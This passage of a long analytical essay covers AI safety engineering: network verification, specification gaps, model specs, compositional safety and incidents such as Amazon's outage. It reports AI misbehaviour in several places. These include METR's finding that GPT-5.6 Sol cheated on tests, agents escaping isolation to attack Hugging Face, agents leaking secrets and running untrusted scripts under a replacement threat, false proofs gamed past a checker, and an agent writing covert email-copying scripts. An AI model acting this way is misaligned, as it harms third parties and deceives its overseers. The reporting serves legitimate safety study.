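Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases are likely to take impractically long with any solver. Ordinary cases have become much easier. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for each of the first 14. It calculates upper and lower limits on the network's values, layer by layer, and splits the problem when those limits are too loose. Graphics processors also speed it up.

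The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the other networks, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller that stabilises a small drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

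VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. However, the design dates from 2014, and some of the properties allowed only one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, were much harder to verify. The two in the competition were tiny and labelled only about 60% of pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN still could not settle 77 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. This claim is hard to assess because the organisers reject a proof only when some tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed most pictures for which a counterexample was easy to find.

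Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers. The number of possible inputs is also a problem. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that nobody can verify a property over so many inputs unless a rule describes which inputs matter, so that a tool need not check each one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete. Their proofs are valid, but they sometimes cannot determine whether a property holds.

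Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner, although a missing counterexample also counted as wrong. Vibecheck, which came second, gave no wrong answers. Two researchers built it in two months by having the AI system Claude Code write the code. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

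The critics are therefore right, for now, that nobody can verify a large deployed model as a whole. But the size of model that can be verified has grown a lot since 2017, so it may be a mistake to base the argument on size.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Even a faster verifier would need a specification to check against, as Parnas said of missile defence. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects and how they move, whereas a camera supplies pixels. "Stay at least one metre from every pedestrian" is easy to write in terms of positions, but someone must also define which images contain a pedestrian. People decide this by looking, without a written rule, but a written definition would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and a man hidden behind the mattress he is carrying, and exclude a mannequin in a shop window.

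Some researchers use a second network to fill the gap. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and four more numbers vary the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. Each of the 21 properties requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance across a small range of distances and surroundings. The two best tools proved eight of them and found counterexamples to 12. The method lets engineers state a requirement in metres rather than pixels. However, the definition of "a picture of a vehicle 20 metres away" is still learned, because it is whatever the drawing network produces, and the proof does not cover scenes that network would never draw.

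Where experts can state the rules, engineers may not need a learned component at all. Farrell and colleagues describe an assistant for hospital emergency departments that applies clinicians' rules to a patient's vital signs, reported symptoms, demographic data and anatomical data, and leaves the final judgement to a clinician. Its designers deliberately made its reasoning easy to examine. Nobody has managed to write comparable rules for recognising people in photographs, but trained networks do it well. This is probably the strongest evidence for using learned components, since a car limited to fully specified components could make little use of its cameras.

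### When a score stands in for the specification

Developers who cannot write a rule for good behaviour usually write a score instead. Suppose a simulated car earns one point per metre of progress, and loses 50 points for running a red light and 10,000 for a collision. Waiting at the light takes a minute, in which the car could have travelled 600 metres. If running the light carries a 1% risk of a collision, the average gain from running it is:

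600 − 50 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 450 points

The developers meant that the car should stop at red lights, but they only set a penalty equal to 50 metres of progress for running one. Training is likely to produce a car that exploits the difference. The developers can raise the penalty to 1,000 points, so that running the light loses 500 points on average. The car may then refuse to cross the line to let an ambulance past, so they will have to add an exception.

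In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets whenever they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. Nobody noticed that the score was a poor substitute for winning until the researchers trained a program to maximise it.

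Far more capable models also exploit scoring rules. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR considers a model to be cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

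| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model did the same work in all three rows. Changing only the definition of success raised the estimate at least 24-fold. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

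The result shows that success under the scoring program's rules can differ on a large scale from success as the testers understood it, which supports the critics of unspecified behaviour. It is also a problem for people who trust test results, because a flawed scoring rule can count failures as successes. The result does not show how training produced the behaviour, and the rate of cheating may partly reflect the test, since METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect it.

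As advocates of learning would point out, the testers recognised the cheating when they saw it, and developers can now penalise it. But a developer can penalise only the cheating it detects, so the model may learn to avoid detection instead. METR says it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

### Written rules for language models

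Developers of language models also write down how a model should behave, in ordinary English. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both consist largely of principles and explanations. Developers can use such documents in training, for example by having one model grade another's answers against the principles.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that such documents do not settle. The team came mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". From the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs, they drew 150,000 at random and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. To make the requests harder, they added versions in which the user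 clearly leans towards one value. In one, a user due to address a board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus rated how far each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favour). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each value and used the larger figure as the measure of disagreement. The threshold for strong disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 6 and the other six score 3. Of the 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 did so across most of them.

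xAI may want its model to behave differently from Google's, so disagreement between companies' models does not mean that any specification is faulty. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared five OpenAI models, all meant to follow the Model Spec. Three judge models read the Spec, the request and each answer, and decided by majority whether the answer complied. The judges found a problem with all five answers for 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and for 5.1% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

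Some of these cases involved principles that contradict each other. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but also avoid helping with harm. When a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone dangerous, refusing breaks the first principle and answering breaks the second. In another case, a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all the OpenAI models refused. The principle of factual accuracy could justify refusing, but the principles that no topic is off limits and that a model should present views from any point of the spectrum could justify writing the essay.

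The judges also read the same principle differently. A parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and one model supplied it. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged it non-compliant because it left out established science. Over 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when judges always agree, was 0.42. A specification has to be precise enough to check behaviour against, and the Model Spec only partly met that standard.

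The findings need some caution. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, yet the judges accepted all five answers for 76% of the random sample, so the Spec gave usable guidance in most of these cases. When all five models fail, the cause may be a shared fault from training rather than a flaw in the Spec. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of the Spec a given model was trained on. The contradictions may also be out of date, because both the Spec and the models have changed.

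The general problem is likely to remain. *Mind the Gap* (2026) observes that when principles conflict, the people or algorithms that rank a model's answers during training have to choose between them. These choices shape the model, but the document does not record them. Feiler and colleagues expected that nobody would settle such conflicts once for everyone, which supports the advocates of growing and learning. Critics can point out, equally fairly, that the unrecorded choices lead to behaviour that nobody specified.

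### Limits, rankings, examples and drafts

Engineers can often avoid the conflicts by specifying only what must never happen, as they do with monitored limits on cars and aircraft. This works for the drone controller in the competition because "returns to steady flight" can be defined in terms of positions and speeds. These results support using enclosure wherever the harm can be measured, but a harm such as misleading a customer needs another method.

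Another possibility is to rank the principles. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* cites a 2026 finding by Liu and colleagues that detailed rankings of values can improve a model's behaviour. But people seldom hold a ranking that applies in every situation. Most would put a patient's privacy above a relative's curiosity but below the needs of the ambulance crew treating the patient.

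Engineers can also infer a specification from examples. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, so it would be useful to prove that a program recognises the question "Are you a robot?" however a user phrases it. Nobody has a formula for whether two sentences mean the same thing, but Marco Casadio and colleagues proposed a substitute for the competition. They generate many rephrasings of a question and convert each one into a point with 30 coordinates. They then find the smallest box containing all these points and require the network to recognise every point in it. The best tools proved that the requirement held for 418 of 1,080 such boxes, which covered chatbot and medical questions, and found counterexamples in the other 662.

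A counterexample here may not be a real failure. In two dimensions, the smallest box around the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which may represent a different question or no sentence at all. The box may also leave out a phrasing that nobody generated. An inferred rule, like a trained network, is limited by its examples. If most drivers in a set of recordings roll slowly through stop signs, the inferred rule may allow it. But unlike a network, the rule is short enough for an engineer to read and reject.

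Language models could do much of the drafting. Zheng and colleagues suggest using them to extract requirements from documents and to find missing assumptions, provided people do not treat the drafts as authoritative. Other programs should check that each requirement is well formed, that all the requirements can hold at once, and that they match how the system has behaved. Every requirement should also trace back to something the whole system needs. These checks would catch many contradictions, but a requirement can pass them and still be too weak, like the specification in Lahiri's example that accepted an empty list.

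A person therefore still has to read the result, which is practical only if it is short. For the robot arm that captures space debris, engineers wrote the 20 requirements in a restricted form of English that a tool converts into logic, as Farrell and colleagues explain. An expert could read all 20 in an afternoon. Reading a ruling on every pair of the 3,307 values, at one minute each, would take more than 40 years of full-time work, and the rulings would still have to allow for context.

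## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

A system could be dangerous even if engineers had a short, sound specification for every part and had verified each part against it. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby says this is why the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines. He uses "emergent misbehavior" for failures that engineers did not predict from the components or the design, though he suspects that calling them emergent adds little. A traffic jam, for example, looks emergent until somebody has a theory that explains it. He attributes all these failures to gaps in the engineers' knowledge.

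### What the engineers did not know

A team may verify that the whole system has properties P, Q and R, but the system can still fail because it lacks a property S that nobody thought to require. S is often hard to think of because it involves concepts that don't apply to the parts individually, such as collision for a brake or gridlock for a single taxi.

They may also not know everything a component can do. A team that buys a component for one function gets its other functions too, and a component that breaks may send false data instead of sending none. Not knowing everything a neural network can do is normal, because training determines its behaviour only on inputs like the training data.

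Or they may have overlooked an interaction. Rushby writes this case in symbols, where ∥ means "running together with", ⊢ means "guarantees" and ⊬ means "does not guarantee":

A ∥ B ⊢ P and A ∥ C ⊢ Q, but A ∥ B ∥ C ⊬ P

One of his examples is the 2002 collision over Überlingen in southern Germany. A passenger jet and a cargo jet were converging, and their collision-avoidance equipment told the passenger jet's crew to climb and the cargo jet's crew to descend. If both crews had obeyed, the jets would have missed each other. But an air traffic controller, who could not see the equipment's advice, had just told the passenger jet's crew to descend. They followed the controller, both jets descended, and 71 people died in the collision. A crew (A) could rely on the equipment (B) or on the controller (C), but the rules were not clear enough about what to do when the two disagreed.

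Rushby suggests three kinds of remedy. Engineers can reduce their ignorance, for example by grading how well they understand each part and replacing the least understood with something simpler. They can block unforeseen behaviour with a wrapper that hides a component's unwanted functions, a partition that stops one program from writing into another's memory, or a monitor that shuts down a misbehaving part. Finally, they can build a system that adapts to unexpected events. The drawback, in his view, is that capable components may act against the aims of the whole, as the pilots of Air France flight 447 did in 2009 when they held up the nose of a stalling aircraft.

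Partitions also block only the interactions that pass through the computer, so parts can still affect each other physically. In 2000 a burst tyre on a Concorde led to a ruptured fuel tank, although no designer had connected the tyres to the tanks. Robotaxis and fire engines can likewise affect each other because they share the road.

### Contracts between two parts

Engineers who want to derive the safety of the whole from its parts usually write assume-guarantee contracts. Such a contract states what a component promises, provided that its surroundings behave in a stated way. In the earlier example of a car with a braking monitor, the distance sensor might promise readings within 5 metres of the truth, provided that it is not snowing. The monitor promises to stop the car in time, provided that the readings are within 5 metres of the truth. The sensor guarantees exactly what the monitor assumes,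 so the two contracts join:

(no snow ⇒ accurate reading) and (accurate reading ⇒ car stops) together give (no snow ⇒ car stops)

If the company later changes the sensor, it has to recheck only the sensor's contract. This is a big advantage with learned components, which developers retrain often.

The reasoning is more complicated when each part relies on the other. In an invented example, a robotaxi fleet and its remote staff each have a contract. The fleet needs quick answers from the staff because a car that waits too long blocks other cars, which then send their own requests.

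| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | At most 20 requests a minute | An answer within one minute |
| Fleet | An answer within one minute | At most 15 requests a minute |

Both contracts can hold while the streets are jammed, even though each promise seems to secure the other. Suppose the cars are sending 30 requests a minute and waiting 15 minutes for answers. The staff's assumption is false, so they have broken no promise, and the same is true of the fleet.

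To rule this out, engineers have to bring in time and show three things:

1. In the first minute, requests are few and answers are quick.
2. If answers have been quick up to any given minute, requests are few in the next.
3. If requests have been few up to any given minute, answers are quick in the next.

The good state then carries over from each minute to the next for as long as the conditions hold. This makes the circular reasoning sound, but it also shows how the system can get stuck. In a power cut, dark signals lead to more requests even while answers are quick. Condition 2 relied on an unstated assumption that the signals were working, which is the kind of overlooked interaction Rushby describes. Once a backlog exists, neither side has any obligation to the other, so the contracts allow the jam to continue after the signals come back on.

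### Contracts between independent owners

In a system of systems, the engineer of the whole rarely sees how the parts work inside. COMPASS, a project by European and Brazilian researchers and companies in the early 2010s, tried to use contracts in place of that knowledge. Fitzgerald, Riddle and colleagues explain that the owner of each constituent system would agree on a range of behaviour that others could rely on. Engineers would write the contracts in a formal language, combine them into a model of the whole, and analyse its emergent behaviour before anyone committed to an expensive design.

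Two companies tried this. Insiel, an Italian firm that makes systems for emergency services, expected to check at the design stage whether a response would meet its time limits if equipment failed or the arrangement of systems changed. Bang & Olufsen, a Danish maker of audio and video equipment, modelled an algorithm that picks a leader among products working together. The company found errors in the model and corrected the program before selling any product that used it.

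The Danish result is more convincing, since Insiel was describing benefits it still expected. But Bang & Olufsen owned the program and could change it, so the case is weak evidence about owners who have no common authority over them. A contract also helps only while its owner keeps to it. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that the members of a system of systems can change their goals and functions, and each change may require someone to renegotiate the contract and analyse the model again.

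### Contracts with probabilities

Nobody can guarantee that a camera will always recognise a car, so a contract for a learned component usually has to be probabilistic. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such contracts with ordinary proofs. Its main example is a simplified emergency brake that must keep a car from getting too close to the one in front.

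A system can be safe even if one of its parts has no guarantee. The car has three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, has no guarantee. The system uses the middle (median) reading. If the true distance is 40 metres and the radar reads 39, the laser 41 and the camera 200, the system uses 41. The median is never outside the range between the radar and laser readings, so if both of those are accurate, the result is accurate whatever the camera reads.

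The guarantees for the radar and the laser both applied in 35% of the simulated scenes, and there the researchers proved that the estimate was accurate. They spent their simulation time on the other 65%. They also proved that the program always brakes fully when the estimated distance is too short, and assumed that the brakes then slow the car as required with a probability of at least 99%. ScenicProver combines such results with this rule:

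P(both contracts hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

If the distance is accurate in at least 96% of scenes and the brakes work in at least 99%, both are true in at least 95%. In the worst case, the two failures never occur in the same scene, so their rates of 4% and 1% add up to 5%. The rule is valid however the failures are related, but the researchers must gather the evidence for each contract independently.

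The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. Each row of the table shows the minimum success rate that eight hours of simulation could establish.

| System | Scenes covered by proof | Testing only the whole | Using contracts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

With the contracts, 15 minutes of simulation established more about the brake than eight hours of testing it as a whole. A hand calculation of the drone's gain gives figures close to the published ones. If 1,800 simulated flights all succeed, the success rate is at least 99.62% with 99.9% confidence, because 0.9962¹⁸⁰⁰ is about 0.001. If a proof covers 53% of scenes, all 1,800 flights can test the other 47%. That is equivalent to 3,830 flights across all scenes (1,800/0.47), which raises the lower bound to 99.82%.

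These results show that the method is sound, but they do not yet show that it works for a real car. Neither example contained a trained network. The "camera" was the true distance plus a small random error, and the drone's visual sensor was a similar imitation. The sensor guarantees were assumed, and both examples were simulated. The 94.59% figure is a lower limit, so the brake may fail less often than one scene in 18, but a brake that did fail that often would be useless on the road. Vin and colleagues call the examples simplified and plan to study a real system.

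People wrote the proofs for the brake by hand, which took a lot of time. The AI system Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes, and a separate program checked them. If this also works for larger systems, the contracts will be harder to obtain than the proofs.

### Parts that fail together

Engineers often multiply reliabilities instead of using ScenicProver's cautious rule. If a system needs all ten of its parts, each part works 99% of the time, and the parts fail independently, the system works 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of the time. The cautious rule gives 90%, so assuming independence makes little difference here. If the parts always failed together, the system would work 99% of the time.

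The assumption that parts fail independently matters a great deal for backups, as it did for three versions of a program that vote. Three copies of one network that each fail 1% of the time may all fail together once in 100 times, rather than once in a million, as they would if their failures were independent.

A fleet's failure rate per car or per mile does not show whether its cars will fail together. If each of 1,000 taxis gets stuck on 1% of evenings, independently of the others, about ten need help on a typical evening and rarely more than 20. If they all respond alike to the same condition, none gets stuck on 99 evenings out of 100 and all 1,000 do on the other. Both fleets average ten stuck cars per evening, but staff who can help 20 at a time will cope only with the first.

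Real systems lie in between. Even language models from different companies share many mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A company that has one model check another's work therefore gets less protection than it might expect.

Giving the checkers different information may help. In a test of its own product, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had several agents review the same code. One saw the whole record of how another agent had written it, one saw only the result, and one saw only the surrounding program. No reviewer caught everything, but together they were more reliable, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Cursor's agents also had problems that no single agent could have,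 such as two planners unknowingly building the same thing in different places and in different ways.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Much of the internet depends on computers that Amazon rents out. On the night of 19 October 2025, a large group of them in Virginia failed, and thousands of websites and apps failed with them. Amazon's report describes a conflict between ordinary programs and mentions no learned component.

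One program regularly drew up plans that listed the network addresses of a large database. Three copies of another program put these plans into effect. Amazon ran them in separate locations so that one could carry on if another failed. With invented plan numbers, this is what happened:

1. One copy checked that plan 100 was newer than the plan in force, started to apply it, and ran unusually slowly.
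2. A second copy quickly applied plan 150 and began deleting plans that were long out of date.
3. The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, replaced plan 150 with plan 100.
4. The second copy deleted plan 100 as out of date, which left the database with no address at all.

Each copy behaved as programmed. The copies were meant to make the system more reliable, but the conflict could not have occurred with only one copy.

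Engineers restored the database in just under three hours, but a system that managed Amazon's physical servers did not recover with it. That system had to renew its hold on a huge number of servers at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, and the repeated attempts lengthened the queue. This jammed state, which circular contracts permit, lasted for about two more hours after the original cause had gone, until engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Amazon also switched off the address programs worldwide until it could correct them.

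The outage involved conventional software with a single owner and, presumably, very thorough testing, so critics of learned components can't attribute every surprise in a large system to training.

### Waymo's cars in the blackout

In the San Francisco blackout two months later, requests to Waymo's remote staff backed up much as the renewals had in Amazon's second failure. Each request was a precaution, so safe behaviour by individual cars arguably helped make the streets unsafe. It is less clear how much the requests contributed, because the power cut would have slowed traffic anyway and nobody has published how many of the long stops were due to pending requests.

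Waymo's remedy, telling the fleet about regional outages, makes the hidden assumption about working signals explicit.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The third incident was an attack by AI agents. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began experiments that ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult test of hacking ability. The agents were "meant to be isolated from one another", according to METR's report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. But about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Redwood Research, a safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR. Hundreds of agents obtained data from Hugging Face's systems.

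OpenAI ran its own investigation in parallel. The outside team had six days to reconstruct the events, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and relied on records that OpenAI supplied. According to an opinion article in War on the Rocks, signs of the communication had been visible inside the company since May, but OpenAI did not understand them until a security alert in July.

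This incident is weak evidence that safe agents can form a dangerous group, although people often cite it as proof, because the individual agents were probably not safe. In *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, AI safety researcher David Krueger told CBS News that OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards for the test. Redwood Research found that the reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

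The group seems to have made things worse. Some agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because others had begun it. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it is not yet clear how strong this influence was. Some agents refused to join, but there is no evidence that any tried to report or stop the others.

The agents' ability to coordinate was also partly planned. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports, from interviews with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. Nobody trained them to attack Hugging Face, but they used a skill that the company wanted them to have. One unreleased model also accounted for most of the attack. Copies of a model tend to respond alike, so hundreds of agents were likely to share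 any weakness found in one.

| Incident | Did the parts behave as designed? | What connected them | Who could change the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | A shared address record | Amazon |
| Waymo | Apparently | The remote staff and the streets | Waymo, the city and the power utility, each in part |
| OpenAI | No | A channel that should not have existed | OpenAI, but not the company under attack |

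In all three cases, engineers knew a good deal about the parts but overlooked a connection. We can say that acceptable parts made an unacceptable whole only in the first two.

### Experiments on groups of agents

Experiments can compare how agents behave together and alone, which incidents cannot do because they have no control group. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with four ways of organising groups of agents, in 180 combinations of model, organisation and task. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate pieces, a group with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked without checking one another also amplified errors about four times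 as much as a group with a coordinator. The study measured competence, not safety, but it undermines any general rule that good agents make a good team, because the results depended on the task and on how the agents' work was checked.

AE Studio, a software company, tested whether a group could persuade an agent to break a security rule. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes the trials. Agents built on nine different models had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping an access token secret. In a forum, 24 other agents had the solution but demanded the token first and told the agent being tested to run an untrusted script. The researchers used an ordinary help forum for comparison.

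| | Forum with the swarm (181 trials) | Ordinary forum |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posted the secret token | 15% | 2% |
| Agent ran the untrusted script | 24% | 0% |

When the researchers told agents that failure would lead to their replacement, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes another 49 runs in which the instructions did not mention the forum. In those runs, 80% of the agents still opened it and 59% signed up. Three posted the token and five ran the script. Of 43 agents that gave away the token, only eight told their users without being asked, although all 43 admitted it when questioned.

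The differences are large, but they may not come from the number of agents. Head Topics does not say whether the ordinary forum made the same demands. If it did not, the trials may mainly show that an agent will hand over a secret in exchange for help, and a single dishonest helper might have done as well as 24.

The results also varied a lot between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 revealed most of the secrets, whereas GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials. By the rule of three, 50 refusals show only that it would comply less than about 6% of the time under the same conditions. Still, better components withstood the group better, which is somewhat reassuring for engineers who work on one component at a time.

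Tests of a model on its own can still make it look safer than it is. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated a month of activity by thousands of agents on a social network. The agents revealed private information more often in extended social exchanges than in tests that asked for a single reply.

Interaction can also improve safety. In September 2026 Google DeepMind published a study of 100 agents that could communicate openly while trying to prove mathematical conjectures. Within an hour, one group found a way to get false proofs accepted, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* The system copied every accepted proof into a library that all the agents could read, which helped the trick to spread (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). But other agents used the same channels to expose the false proofs, warn their peers, organise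 boycotts and suggest a better check. They could also send complaints to the researchers, though nobody was actively monitoring that channel.

This case study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how often the honest agents would prevail. Bau Lab (2026) describes 16 incidents, including a smaller example in which one agent noticed that somebody was repeatedly trying to manipulate it and warned another. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy that nobody had asked for. Engineers who judge a group only by its worst member would miss such effects.

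### Making the shared environment safe

Engineers who cannot foresee every interaction can try to limit which interactions are possible. Rushby proposed something like this and called it a "crazy idea". Engineers would first build and verify the partitions, wrappers and monitors. These would form an environment in which the properties of separate parts combine reasonably safely, so engineers could return to verifying one part at a time. The idea looks more reasonable now that many of the parts are networks that nobody can verify completely.

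How far it can work depends on who controls the environment. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations. In the first, one organisation runs all the agents, as OpenAI did, and can change anything. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, but none can correct a fault alone. In the third, the agents operate on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. These correspond roughly to the directed, collaborative and virtual types of systems of systems. As control weakens, safety depends more on shared standards and public infrastructure, such as a reliable way to identify an agent and its owner. Reid and colleagues find that some risks in open environments are not the responsibility of any existing organisation.

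Even an owner with full control has to know which connections exist. OpenAI owned the test environment and meant to keep the agents apart, but they still found a channel. The open internet offers far more channels. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that agents researchers believe were OpenAI's also used a public wiki to trade answers on a timed test, and that volunteers have since traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including one about high-school chemistry. The people who run such sites never agreed to take part in anyone's safety measures and have little reason to watch for agents.

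Closing every channel might also remove something useful. The DeepMind researchers argue that agents without legitimate channels will create hidden ones, and that developers should offer them good channels and monitor those. The behaviour of the honest agents supports the recommendation to provide monitored channels. The claim that agents would otherwise create hidden ones is more doubtful, because all 100 agents had open channels and the study could not show what they would have done without them.

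On city streets, a safer environment would consist of fairly ordinary measures, such as backup batteries for traffic signals and a firm limit on how long an empty taxi may block a junction. The city would have to pay for the batteries, although much of the benefit would go to Waymo. They would have kept the signals lit for a while on 20 December but made no difference on 4 July, when the taxis ran out of charge.

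## Whether a system that no one fully understands can be trusted

Amazon explained its October 2025 outage within days because people at the company knew the programs involved and could read their code. OpenAI found a much smaller incident harder to explain. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The company suspected this was a side effect of training its models to resist malicious instructions, but said it was uncertain.

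Probably no single person understood everything about either system. At Amazon, though, every program had somebody who understood it, whereas nobody could fully explain the behaviour of OpenAI's model. If U(p, x) means that person p understands part x, the two conditions are:

Spread knowledge: for every x there is some p such that U(p, x)

Missing knowledge: there is some x for which no p satisfies U(p, x)

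Interactions have to count as parts here, including the one between Concorde's tyres and its fuel tanks.

### Relying on what other people know

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having read the studies. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such beliefs can be rational. If Ann has good reason to think that Ben has good reason to believe something, Ann has good reason to believe it too, even if she could not follow Ben's evidence. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, notes that Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of his beliefs himself, but nobody has the time or intellect to do this for every belief. Experts also rely on evidence they haven't checked. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom would not have known how the others arrived at a given number.

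Ben may be relying on Carla, but somebody at the end of the chain has to have the evidence. For an airliner's wing, the passenger relies on the regulator, who relies on the engineers who bent a test wing until it broke. For a neural network, whether anybody has the evidence depends on the claim. If the claim is that the network found 998 of the 1,000 cyclists in a set of recordings, the testers have the evidence, but there may be nobody with good evidence about why it recognises cyclists.

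It can be reasonable to trust a system that nobody understands, but only for claims that somebody has tested. By contrast, engineers who know why a wing holds can predict how it will behave under untested loads.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis, is a better precedent than aspirin because it had a proper trial. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council reported results for 107 patients. All of them rested in bed, and 55, chosen at random, also received the drug. After six months, four of the 55 had died, compared with 14 of the other 52. Biologists worked out only later how streptomycin stops bacteria from making proteins.

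Random allocation made an explanation unnecessary because it tends to spread the differences between patients evenly over the two groups, including differences no one has thought of. The drug was therefore the only likely cause of such a large gap. Driverless cars have had no comparable trial. Nobody assigned journeys at random to Waymo's cars and human drivers, which is why much of the argument about Waymo's record concerns the choice of comparison group.

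A trial's results carry over to later patients because human bodies change very slowly. Kidneys clear a drug in 2026 much as they did in 1948. The drug stays the same too, since a manufacturer generally needs a regulator's approval to alter it. But the results may not apply to people unlike those in the trial. Thalidomide, which a German company began selling as a safe sedative in 1957, had not been properly tested in pregnancy, and it caused birth defects in an estimated 10,000 babies or more.

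Even streptomycin's benefit largely disappeared. The drug and the patients' bodies had not changed, but in most of the treated patients the bacteria became resistant. After five years, 32 of the 55 treated patients had died, compared with 35 of the 52 in the control group. Doctors solved the problem by adding a second drug, which made resistance much less likely.

Medicine is a good precedent for trusting a system that no one can explain, as long as the system and its surroundings stay the same. Software such as Waymo's changes, as do its surroundings, and a new driving network is more like a new drug than a new batch of an old one. Medicine offers much less support for trusting a system whose makers change it faster than anyone can test it.

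### Code that nobody has read

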